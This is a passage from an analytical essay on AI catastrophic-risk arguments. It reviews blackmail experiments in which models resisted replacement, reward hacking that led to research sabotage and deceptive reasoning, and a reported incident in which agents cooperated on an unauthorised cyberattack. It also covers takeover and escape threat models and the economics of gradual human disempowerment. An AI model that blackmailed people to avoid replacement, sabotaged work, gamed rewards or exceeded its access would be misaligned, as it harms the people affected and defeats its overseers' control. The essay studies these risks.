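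Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, tested whether AI models would harm the organisations they worked for. They gave 16 models from several developers access to email at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model had a goal to pursue and learned that an executive planned to replace it with a system with a different goal. It also learned that the executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Direct instructions against such behaviour reduced the blackmail but didn't eliminate it.

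The models' behaviour looks like instrumental convergence, since they protected their position to pursue their goals. However, the researchers had built the scenario to leave few options besides failure and harm, and had put the incriminating information where the model would notice it. Anthropic acknowledged both points and said it had seen no evidence of this behaviour in real use. Models can therefore behave this way under pressure, but the rates don't measure how often they would do so in an office.

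Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the trials in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This makes it less likely that the model was acting out a story for the testers. It also suggests that ordinary safety tests could miss bad behaviour when a model recognises them as tests. But the researchers didn't control what the model believed, so something else may explain part of the difference.

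In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) criticise research on AI scheming more broadly. They compare it with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers relied too much on anecdotes and attributed human traits to animals too readily. The blackmail experiment avoids some of this criticism because it reports rates over many trials and compares conditions. It still doesn't show that a model has a lasting desire to survive rather than a tendency to continue a dramatic story in the expected way.

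A second Anthropic experiment examined how such behaviour could arise. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also behaved worse in tests unrelated to cheating. When asked to work on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of trials. When asked about its goals, it reasoned about deceiving its developers in 50 per cent of its answers.

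Ordinary safety training taught the model to behave well in conversation, but it continued to misbehave when it acted as an agent. The training improved how the model appeared without removing the problem, which is close to what Christiano feared. The researchers also found that simply telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable eliminated most of the wider misconduct, although the model continued to cheat. One likely explanation is that the model had learned to associate forbidden cheating with being a bad actor in general.

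The experiment is stronger evidence than the blackmail scenario of how training can cause misalignment, because the tasks were real and nobody trained the model to sabotage research. But the researchers had given the model information on how to cheat and had selected tasks where cheating worked. They found the misconduct easy to detect and didn't consider the model dangerous.

### What takeover would require

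To take over, a system that seeks influence needs a decisive strategic advantage. *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion* (Mennen, 2017) compares the threshold for gaining this advantage with the threshold for starting an intelligence explosion. AI starts an intelligence explosion when it becomes sufficiently better than human researchers at creating AI. It gains a decisive strategic advantage when it becomes sufficiently better than humanity at shaping the world as a whole. If AI turns out to be relatively bad at AI research and relatively good at gaining power, it could gain that advantage without an intelligence explosion.

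In 2017, Mennen could argue that general AI might not cause an intelligence explosion by pointing out that AI wasn't yet good at programming AI. That argument is weaker now that AI agents write much of the code at leading AI companies. However, AI that outperforms human researchers could still fail to start an explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough. Mennen also suggests that an AI system might choose not to build a more capable successor because it couldn't make the successor share its goals.

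An AI system might be able to threaten humanity without being better than people at everything. Sotala, in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, proposes that its offensive ability in some field only has to overcome humanity's defences. His main example is biological warfare. If attack is easier than defence, a fairly small advantage in one field could be enough. Sotala cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argues that attackers usually benefit from new technology first and need to get past defenders only once. Schneier adds that society still usually wins, because attackers can't do enough damage to destroy it.

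Sotala's second condition is that the system can rebuild after the attack. An AI that destroyed civilisation while it still depended on power stations run by people would soon stop working. This dependence protects people now, but it would weaken as companies automated power stations, factories and repairs. The dependence could also fail to deter a system that expected people to destroy it anyway, since the system might prefer a small chance of survival to none.

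A system's goals also affect how much ability it needs to take over. If it cared about the happiness of people now alive, it would have to do so without killing many of them, which is harder. A system that didn't care about people could use cruder methods. In this respect, a badly misaligned system could be dangerous at a lower level of ability than a slightly misaligned one.

### How large a lead is enough

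Another way to take over is to be far enough ahead in technology generally. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, assumed that AI would cause something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that, at several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. At the faster pace, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should therefore be enough. Technology projects often have leads of that size. A leading AI company could keep its discoveries secret while using everything its rivals published, so Kokotajlo expected its lead to grow. He put the chance that one project would become able to take over at 30 per cent or more.

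Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a company has 100 secret ideas and its nearest rival discovers 100 ideas a year. The company is one year ahead. If AI makes the rival ten times faster, the rival can discover them in about five weeks, and the company would need 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

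Faster progress reduces both the lead a company needs and the lead it has. Kokotajlo compares this to two cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they are still three seconds apart. If most of a company's progress comes from discoveries that everyone can use, its lead in time shrinks. Keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

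The correction makes takeover by a single AI project much less likely if many companies contribute to progress. The leading American companies are only months apart, so one of them would have to pull ahead of the others as well as speed up. Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was possible if about 30 per cent of the important research happened inside one company. He also noted that a company wouldn't have to defeat a government in war if it could gain control of it through lobbying and other political methods.

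### Strength in numbers

AI systems could also become powerful together, without any of them being cleverer than a person. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, starts from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Once a company has trained the first human-level system, it can use the same computers to run many copies. If training takes C operations and each copy needs r operations per second, then

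number of copies for one year = C ÷ (r × 31.5 million)

because a year has about 31.5 million seconds. Karnofsky takes C as 10^30 and r as 10^14, which gives about 300 million copies. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

Both inputs are open to question. Karnofsky adapted them from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computation human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the brain. His value for r is about a tenth of the report's central estimate, and his value for C is about ten times its central estimate of what would be available in 2036. At 2021 prices, 10^30 operations would have cost around $10 trillion. For comparison, Epoch AI has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in 2025.

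| Training operations (C) | Operations per second per copy (r) | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10^14 | about 300 million |
| 10^30 | 10^15 | about 30 million |
| 10^29 | 10^15 | about 3 million |
| 5 × 10^26 | 10^13 | about 1.6 million |
| 5 × 10^26 | 10^14 | about 160,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 10^15 | about 16,000 |

A tenfold error in either input changes the result tenfold. With Grok 4's training computation and Karnofsky's own value for r, the estimate falls from 300 million copies to 160,000, roughly the workforce of a large technology company. If the computation used in training runs grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips has, it would take more than six years to rise from 5 × 10^26 operations to 10^30.

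But r may be too high. A language model needs roughly two operations per active parameter to produce each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 100 billion active parameters that produces 50 tokens a second uses about 10^13 operations per second, which would raise the number of copies from 160,000 to 1.6 million. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that by about 2027 the computers that train a powerful model will be able to run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Copies don't sleep, so each could work more than four times as many hours as a full-time employee. If training took 100 days instead of a year, the computers used for it could run 3.65 times as many copies at once.

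Karnofsky's central point holds even if there are far fewer than three hundred million copies, because companies would want to buy more computers for such profitable workers. However, he assumes that the copies would work together against people. He answers the objection that rival companies' AI systems would keep one another in check by saying that this wouldn't help if the systems cooperated across companies. That is correct, but it makes cooperation the most important assumption in the argument, because copies that obeyed different owners would not act as a single force.

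### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents cooperated when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

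The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August.

The incident makes Karnofsky's assumption about cooperation more plausible, since hundreds of agents worked together without being told to. It also fits a modest version of instrumental convergence, in which systems gain unauthorised access because it helps with a narrow goal. But the test was about cyberattacks, so the agents were already looking for ways into computer systems, and METR didn't find that they wanted lasting power. About 500 of them didn't join in. People also regained control, but might not have if the agents had been more capable or the company had depended on them to investigate.

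### A correlated failure of automation

In Christiano's account, people could lose control without any single system conquering the world. At first, influence-seeking systems gain influence by being useful. They earn money for their owners, give sensible advice and take on more responsibility in companies, police forces and armies. Occasionally one fails badly, for example when an automated company steals its customers' money, and people fix the problem or shut the system down.

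As long as failures are isolated, a misbehaving system gains little, because people and other machines can stop it. But once society depends so heavily on AI that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together, an influence-seeking system would have more to gain from its position after a breakdown than from continuing to behave well. Christiano expects the breakdown to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a few systems respond badly, and their failures put other systems in unfamiliar situations, where they fail too.

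Using many AI systems provides little protection if they share weaknesses. Suppose each of ten unrelated systems fails on 1 per cent of days. The chance that all ten fail on a given day is 1 in 10^20. If the ten are copies of one model and fail under the same conditions, the chance is 1 in 100. Companies that buy AI from the same few developers may therefore be much less safe than they would conclude from their own records.

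The loss of control could also be quiet. Christiano imagines military leaders who give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. Any response they attempt depends on the same systems.

People would probably see some failures before it came to this. Christiano worries that fixing every small failure could leave society without a medium-sized one that would justify expensive precautions. This is possible, but governments sometimes act after small accidents, and the Hugging Face attack, though far from a catastrophe, led OpenAI to interrupt valuable work. The harder problem is that companies and armies that reduced their dependence on AI would be at a disadvantage against rivals that kept using it.

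### Whether smaller advantages are easier to contain

Mennen concedes that AI systems would be easier to contain without an intelligence explosion. They would exceed human ability by a smaller margin, so their attempts to take over would be more likely to fail. People would also have a better chance of seeing the danger coming and correcting a system that had gone wrong. If this is right, safeguards that would be hopeless against a vastly superhuman system, such as restricted internet access and constant monitoring, could work for years.

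But those safeguards have to work for every copy. Suppose a company runs 160,000 copies and each has a one-in-a-million chance of escaping its controls in a given year. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one escape is about 15 per cent. With 300 million copies, the company should expect about 300 escapes a year. The copies aren't really independent, so escapes might be rarer but involve many copies at once, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

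Before an escaped copy could rule the world, it would have to find computers to run on, avoid detection and gain the offensive and rebuilding abilities in Sotala's test, and people could stop it at any of these stages. Mennen points out that slower progress would make it more likely for many AI systems to gain a decisive advantage over humans without gaining one over each other. Containing a single rogue copy would then help little, because people would already depend on the other systems to run the economy and watch for rogue copies.

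## Replacement of human labour and the loss of economic influence

People could lose most of their influence even if every AI system obeyed its owner. Most adults have some economic power because others need their work. An employer who treats staff badly may lose them, and a government whose citizens stopped working would soon run out of money. If AI did the work instead, employers and governments would lose much less by neglecting people.

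Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues develop this concern in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which describes a slow and effectively irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, government and culture, without a seizure of power. They assume that AI keeps improving, but not that it improves explosively or that AI systems conspire.

### Why institutions serve people

The argument consists of six claims:

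1. Economies, governments and other large social systems shape the future, and at present they mostly give people what they want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways. They act deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on their labour and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
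4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people. AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse. A rich industry, for example, can pay for lobbying that makes it richer.
6. If many systems drifted at once, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to feed themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe.

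The argument depends most on the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need human labour. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed human labour. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, hauliers and baristas supply it because customers will pay, even if they don't care about those customers. Most customers can pay because someone else will pay for their work.

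Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for human workers has limited how badly societies treat people, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs would eventually collapse. An economy that ran on AI would not have that limit. The need for labour has never guaranteed decent treatment, however. Slave economies relied completely on people they brutalised, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have done abhorrent things while they still needed human workers.

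### From wages to spending

About 60 per cent of American output goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of output. These shares can total more than 100 per cent because the first measures output as income and the second measures it as spending. Wages pay for much of what consumers buy, so if AI replaced most workers, households would lose their main income and much of their power to decide what companies make.

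Workers and consumers also use their economic power deliberately, by striking, boycotting companies and refusing to work in industries they think harmful. AI workers would weaken all three. A company that nobody wants to work for could staff itself with AI, and strikers have little leverage over an employer that can run without them.

Kulveit and colleagues describe four incentives that would lead companies to replace people:

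- **Competition.** If AI makes better and faster decisions about investment or supplies, a company that waits for human approval will fall behind.
- **Ease of copying.** A human expert needs years of training. A company that has one capable AI system can make another for the price of the computing power.
- **Lighter regulation.** Employers have to respect minimum wages and safety rules and pay social security contributions. Few equivalent rules apply to AI.
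- **Falling investment in human skills.** People and companies stop paying for training in work they expect AI to take over.

If AI is regulated more lightly than human labour, this can lead a company to choose AI even when it costs more than a worker's pay. Suppose an hour of a worker's time costs an employer $30, including $7 in payroll taxes and insurance, and an AI system does the same work for $26. The employer saves $4 by switching, although the worker would have done the job for $23.

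A forecast that AI will replace workers can help make itself true by discouraging investment in training. Suppose a course costs $60,000 and raises a graduate's pay by $10,000 a year, so that it pays for itself in six years. A student who expects AI to take over the job in five years won't enrol, even if AI would have needed fifteen. Employers then find fewer trained people and have another reason to buy AI. The weaker incentive to invest in skills would probably affect junior jobs first, because a company that hires a beginner is partly paying for skills it will use later.

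All four are ordinary commercial motives, so this part of the argument is convincing. They explain why companies would want to switch, but they don't show how quickly companies could do so.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People can lose influence while their standard of living stays the same or improves. Suppose an economy's output triples while labour's share of it falls from 60 to 20 per cent:

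| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Labour's share | 60% | 20% |
| Total wages | 60 | 60 |
| All other income | 40 | 240 |

Total wages haven't changed, so if prices are stable, workers can buy as much as before. But their share of income is a third of what it was. Workers used to have one and a half times as much to spend as owners, and owners now have four times as much as workers. This puts workers at a disadvantage when both groups want something scarce, such as land near a city or advertising before an election. This relative disempowerment could easily go unnoticed while output is growing.

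In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich by the usual measures. AI needs land, energy and raw materials, and its owners may be able to outbid households for them. If workers in the example spend 20 of their 60 on food, housing and energy, their wages will no longer cover these necessities once prices more than triple. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies might stop maintaining supply chains that serve only people. Entertainment could still be almost free, because the cognitive work of producing it would be cheap.

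Absolute disempowerment could clearly be an existential catastrophe, but relative disempowerment is harder to classify. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would also be an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its chosen ends. Their conclusion holds if AI systems control the remaining 80 per cent of income. If that income belongs to people who can spend it as they like, humanity has kept its influence even though workers have lost theirs.

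### What economic models predict

The numbers in the table match a model of work after general AI by Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*. Restrepo, an economist who discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that AI can do any job if it has enough computing power. He separates work that is essential for growth, such as producing energy, from work the economy could grow without, such as arts and crafts. AI eventually does all the essential kinds of work, though people may do some of it too. In the simplest version, where all work is essential, output becomes

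A × (Q + H)

where Q is the available computing power, H is the computing power that AI would need to replicate all human work, and A is the output from each unit of computing power. A person's work is worth exactly as much as the computing power it saves, so total wages are A × H and labour's share is H ÷ (Q + H). If A is 1 and H is 60, then:

| Computing power (Q) | Output | Total wages | Labour's share |
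|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 240 | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| 5,940 | 6,000 | 60 | 1% |

Once AI could do all essential work, labour's share of income would fall from 60 to 20 per cent in about 18 months if computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips has. Physical work would also need machines and energy, which are slower to produce than chips.

None of this requires an intelligence explosion. Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does the scientific research. Output then grows 1 + 1/β times as fast as computing power, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth is faster but doesn't accelerate without limit, and labour's share of income still falls towards zero.

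Restrepo's model is more encouraging about the level of wages. He proves that total wages would be no lower than before general AI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they would earn the old wage. If they earned less in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output, but a competitive economy already uses its workers as productively as possible. So their wages in the AI economy must be at least as high as before.

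The proof fails if production also needs scarce resources such as land, because the workers in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Restrepo replies that wages and rents together would still rise, but a worker who owns no land could be worse off. His result also concerns total income, so some workers could lose a great deal while others gain.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, shows how much land could matter. He uses a standard formula for output,

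Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

where A now stands for technology, L for human and AI labour together, K for capital such as factories and roads, and W for land. The exponents a, b and c are positive and add up to 1. A worker's wage is the extra output from one more unit of labour. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of g while land and technology stay fixed, the wage changes by a factor of g^(−c).

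Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, and AI increases the labour supply a thousandfold. If capital grows just as much, wages fall by half. If capital doesn't grow at all, because AI multiplies faster than people can build factories, wages fall by 94 per cent. Better technology could offset these losses, but it would have to double productivity in the first case and raise it almost sixteenfold in the second. If land didn't matter (c = 0), wages would hold steady as labour and capital grew together, which fits Restrepo's result.

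Barnett thinks technology may keep wages rising for many years but can't do so forever. Productivity growth of only 1 per cent a year would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, which is hard to believe. He guesses there is a one-in-three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. The formula supports the direction of his argument, but the probabilities are his own judgement.

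Other recent models show that wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the outcome depends on σ, which measures how readily employers switch between people and AI when their relative price changes. More AI lowers labour's share if σ is above 1, but it lowers wages only if σ is above 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital. If α is 0.3, more AI raises wages and reduces labour's share when σ is between 1 and about 3.3. As AI becomes able to do more of each job, σ should rise, and it could eventually exceed 1/α, at which point more AI would lower wages too.

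Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that labour's falling share of income accounted for 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. They also find that labour's share in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries is still above the level that would maximise wages, so more automation should raise pay. This is good evidence against assuming that a smaller share means lower pay. But the data predate current AI, and Autor and Kausik expect the shift in income away from labour to cause serious social and political problems.

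Averages also do not show who gains. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models three groups of workers. In the model, workers whom AI can replace earn less in absolute terms as AI improves. Pay grows faster than the economy for those who help to build AI, and at the same rate as the economy for those who make final goods.

In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers as a whole would benefit from full automation. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's workers already benefit from machines that do part of their jobs, so going from partial to full automation could still make them worse off. *Discussion* also notes that the owners of AI might gain so much political power that workers no longer received what their work was worth. Restrepo's wage formula assumes that workers are paid fairly in a competitive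 market, so it can't show what would happen if that market broke down.

### Living on property instead of wages

Tom Davidson objects in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from August 2025, that people don't need wages if they have other income. AI systems don't own anything by default, so if they do all the work, the income goes to the people who own them. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among them might keep those wages very low, or governments could tax those wages at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people. Competition doesn't force anyone to give AI systems property, because an owner can let AI run a business unsupervised and still keep the profit.

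Davidson concludes that economic power would become concentrated among a few people rather than be lost by humanity as a whole. He can imagine everyone losing control even if engineers had solved alignment, but he guesses this is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also rejects the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself, because a well-aligned system might serve people's interests better than they could themselves.

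His argument is a strong reply to the claim that everyone would lose economic influence, but even if it is right, most people might. Suppose that, in the earlier example, everyone earns the same wage and a tenth of the population owns nine-tenths of the property. The other 90 per cent receive 58 of the 100 units of income before the change and 78 of 300 after it. They are a third richer, but their share has fallen from 58 to 26 per cent, and it will keep falling if income from property keeps growing while wages stand still.

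Owners can also lose economic influence if other assets become more valuable than theirs. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position at the start of the Industrial Revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs even though land was still valuable. A pension fund invested heavily in office buildings could fall behind in the same way if AI replaced the people who work in them.

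Government transfers raise a different problem, because the state could stop paying them. Governments now depend on taxes from people's work. If they taxed AI companies instead and paid people an income, people would depend on a government that no longer needed taxes from their work. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people who had lost their economic influence would have to rely on their political influence instead.

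Retired people show that a society can support adults who don't work. Pensions have survived many changes of government, and the law protects savers even if they can't go on strike. But pensioners also vote, and they live among workers who hope to retire one day. Nobody has tested whether these protections would last if hardly anyone worked and the government no longer needed workers' taxes.

Davidson suggests making the income more secure by having the government tax AI, give everyone a share of the money and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. Once people owned the investments, they wouldn't need a new vote on redistribution every year, and a government that wanted to cut them off would have to confiscate their property openly. This is better than an annual payment, but it requires a lot of capital. At a 5 per cent return, an income of $30,000 a year requires $600,000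 per person. Restrepo proposes treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. Either plan would be easier to adopt while workers still had the bargaining power to demand it.

Owners of AI could also be rich on paper but control very little. In his notes, Davidson tries to make the best case against his own view by describing a scenario in which people have to use slightly misaligned AI to compete. The AI diverts more than 99 per cent of the value it creates to its own purposes and gives its owner the rest. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely, partly because a small number of powerful people would notice the problem and could agree to stop it. On this account, ordinary people would rely on the good sense and good will of that small group.

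### Comparative advantage

Even if AI were better than people at everything, there could still be work for people to do. The economist Noah Smith explains why in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted with clarifications in 2026). A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than someone else would. Suppose a certain amount of computing power lets AI act as a doctor for an hour and produce $1,000 of value, while a human doctor produces only $200. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering, using it for medicine would produce $1,000 less, so it would be better to use the AI for engineering and have the human doctor treat the patient.

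This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that the human doctor will earn a good living. Suppose an AI copy costs $1 an hour and makes 50 units of some product in that time. Each unit then costs 2 cents. A person who makes 2 units an hour can earn only 4 cents, because at any higher wage the employer would use AI. The person's earnings depend on the price of an hour of AI:

| Price of an hour of AI | Cost of each unit | Person's hourly earnings |
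|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2 cents | 4 cents |
| $25 | 50 cents | $1 |
| $500 | $10 | $20 |

A person can have a comparative advantage in every case in this table and still starve in the first two. Barnett also argues that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy food. The principle implies that both sides gain from trade, but not how much each gains.

Smith expects AI's time to stay expensive even as computing power becomes abundant. He argues that abundant AI would make society richer, that a richer society would want more from AI, and that AI would always have something more valuable to do than the work it left to people. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, when computing power is the main constraint, its value falls as its supply grows and then levels off. Human wages level off with it while the rest of the economy keeps growing. Smith's example of the doctor shows that people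 may keep their jobs, but to show that their pay would rise with the economy, he would need to explain why the value of computing power wouldn't level off.

Smith doesn't claim that good wages are guaranteed. His argument works only if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people, such as the difficulty of making chips. He thinks such a limit is plausible because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years. Energy and land are different, because people need them too. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their owners got rid of them when it became more profitable to use city land and human effort for something else. Smith therefore wants laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land that people need.

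Such laws could prevent absolute disempowerment even if wages fell, because they would protect food and fuel directly. But a country that limited its data centres would give up some growth, and its government would have to resist pressure from AI companies and competition from countries without limits.

### New kinds of work

Predictions that machines will make workers redundant have a poor record. Almost everyone once worked on farms, but people now do a far greater variety of jobs. Smith notes that nobody worked in digital media marketing in 1950, and that the median American earned about 50 per cent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation. When a machine makes something cheaper, people can spend the money they save on other things, which somebody has to make. New technology also creates new tasks.

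Machines can also take over one of a worker's tasks without replacing the worker. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* gives the example of radiologists. AI has surpassed them at interpreting chest X-rays, but radiologists also talk to patients, coordinate with other doctors and judge whether an abnormality needs treatment. If reading X-rays becomes cheap, hospitals may order more of them and need more people to act on the results.

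Automation has historically created new jobs for people, but general AI would change this pattern because it could learn the new jobs too. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to decide what to calculate. Power looms made cloth cheaper, which created jobs that looms couldn't do, so people did them. If AI can do most cognitive work, people will keep a new job only until AI learns it, which might take less time than training a person. The historical record is strong evidence about the effects of machines that do particular tasks, but weaker evidence about the effects of a machine that can do almost any task.

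People might still prefer that humans do some kinds of work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, which matters to spectators because human beings struggle and achieve something. Restrepo is sceptical about many such cases. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best therapists and was available at any hour. Some patients would probably accept the AI, but others would still want a human.

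Even a modest preference for human work could prevent labour's share of income from falling to zero. If people always spent 10 per cent of their income on things that only humans could provide, labour would receive up to 10 per cent of output, and wages would grow with the economy. But buyers would need an income to spend, and if a small group owned nearly everything, most of these jobs would serve that group.

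### How far away this is

Labour's share of output is the simplest measure of how close an economy is to this scenario, and historically the share has been far higher than the scenario implies. Kulveit and colleagues describe the American share as remarkably stable at around 60 per cent for more than a century. To reach 20 per cent in 20 years, it would have to fall by 2 percentage points a year. Autor and Kausik find that the share has declined since the 1950s, but wages rose as it did.

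Evidence from AI companies in 2026 shows much faster change. Anthropic's engineers merge far more code than they did in 2024, and OpenAI's agents have become much better at short research tasks. But software companies that make AI are the most likely to benefit from it early, so their experience is a poor guide to what to expect in hospitals or building firms.

Macroeconomists expect smaller effects in the near term. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that Daron Acemoglu's estimates of AI's effect on productivity are fairly modest. It also describes work by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who found that companies often have to reorganise and invest heavily in a new technology before measured productivity rises. Statistics can therefore understate a technology's eventual effect for years. The review finds far more disagreement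 about the longer term. For example, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh describe scenarios in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse on the way to general AI.

We could not tell from rising wages which of these scenarios we were in. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate a path, inspired by Korinek and Suh's simulations, on which wages grow at first and then collapse before AI has automated every task. While a few tasks still need people, the workers who do them can become more valuable, but they lose this advantage once too little of that work remains. If a government waited for wages to fall before acting, its workers could already have lost most of their bargaining power.

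Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose other measures that might give an earlier warning. Statisticians could report AI's share of output separately from the shares of labour and other capital. They could also track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money the systems spend without supervision. These figures would help show whether people still direct the economy, which wages and total output cannot show.

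## Automated companies and interacting systems that no one directs

Groups of people sometimes produce results that none of them wants. Fishing crews can empty a sea even though every crew would prefer the fish to last, because a boat that holds back only leaves more for the others. Similarly, automated companies would each have a commercial reason to hand more decisions to AI, and together they could end up running an economy that no person or AI system had planned.

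*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) describes how interacting systems that no one directs could lead to human extinction. In a multipolar world, many companies, states or AI systems hold power and none dominates, so the danger he describes doesn't come from a single system taking over.

### The production web

Critch's story has five main steps:

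1. Technology companies sell AI "management assistants" that study a firm's finances, workflows and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff without them.
2. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces even some chief executives.
3. The most automated firms negotiate fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join up with robotic factories that can build almost anything. They form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it, and within a few years most of them have replaced all their workers.
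4. Human-run banks are too slow for these firms, which switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they would need to follow the money. Even the firms' own boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or just keeping them content. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that it is hard to show in court that consumers have suffered.
5. People finally agree that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then they depend on the firms for basic needs and can't shut down the well-defended factories. The firms gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

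No AI system in this story plots against people. One company's software learns to upgrade the management assistant, but the story doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. The first three steps are fairly plausible because they require only the commercial motives that already lead firms to replace workers. The last two are less plausible because owners, courts and governments would all have to fail.

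### Why the order of automation doesn't matter

Critch calls the competition behind the story a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to continue no matter which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is at the front chooses the route, and different people may be at the front at different times.

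To show that the production web is a process of this kind, Critch retells the story with software replacing engineers first and a firm later extending it to management. The order makes little difference, as an invented example shows. Suppose a project needs ten days of management and ten days of engineering, and automation cuts either job to half a day. A firm that automates one job finishes in 10.5 days instead of 20. When it automates the other, it finishes in one day, about a tenfold improvement. Whichever job still needs people becomes the bottleneck, so the firm has an even stronger reason to automate it.

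In a third version, some banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on what the firms spend and why. But countries with looser rules attract more firms and boom economically, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. In a fourth version, programs that trade in a new digital currency produce the same outcome much faster, and automated factories are spreading over the Earth's surface after about a year.

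These variations show that the order of automation doesn't matter if competition is strong and regulators fall behind. Critch assumes both conditions in every version without showing that they would hold. Real companies can stay inefficient for years without going bankrupt, and customers may refuse to deal with a company that has no people in it.

If Critch is right, persuading one company to hold back won't be enough, because its rivals will take its place. The same is true of a single AI developer in a race. Critch notes that persuading a whole group to skip a restaurant can be easier than persuading one person to leave the group. Similarly, a rule for an entire industry could be easier to sustain than one firm's restraint. He also thinks some of these processes are good for people, and he supports a proposal for companies to compete to provide regulation.

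### Would aligned companies do this?

Paul Christiano, whose own account of a slow catastrophe has much in common with Critch's, doubted that aligned companies would behave like this. He argued that an aligned company could automate everything, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as possible, but would then use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. If food or oxygen became scarce, its AI would work as hard to secure them as it would electricity. Long before that, an aligned AI chief executive would have explained the danger to the board. Christiano asked Critch to name a specific decision in which such a company would act against its shareholders.

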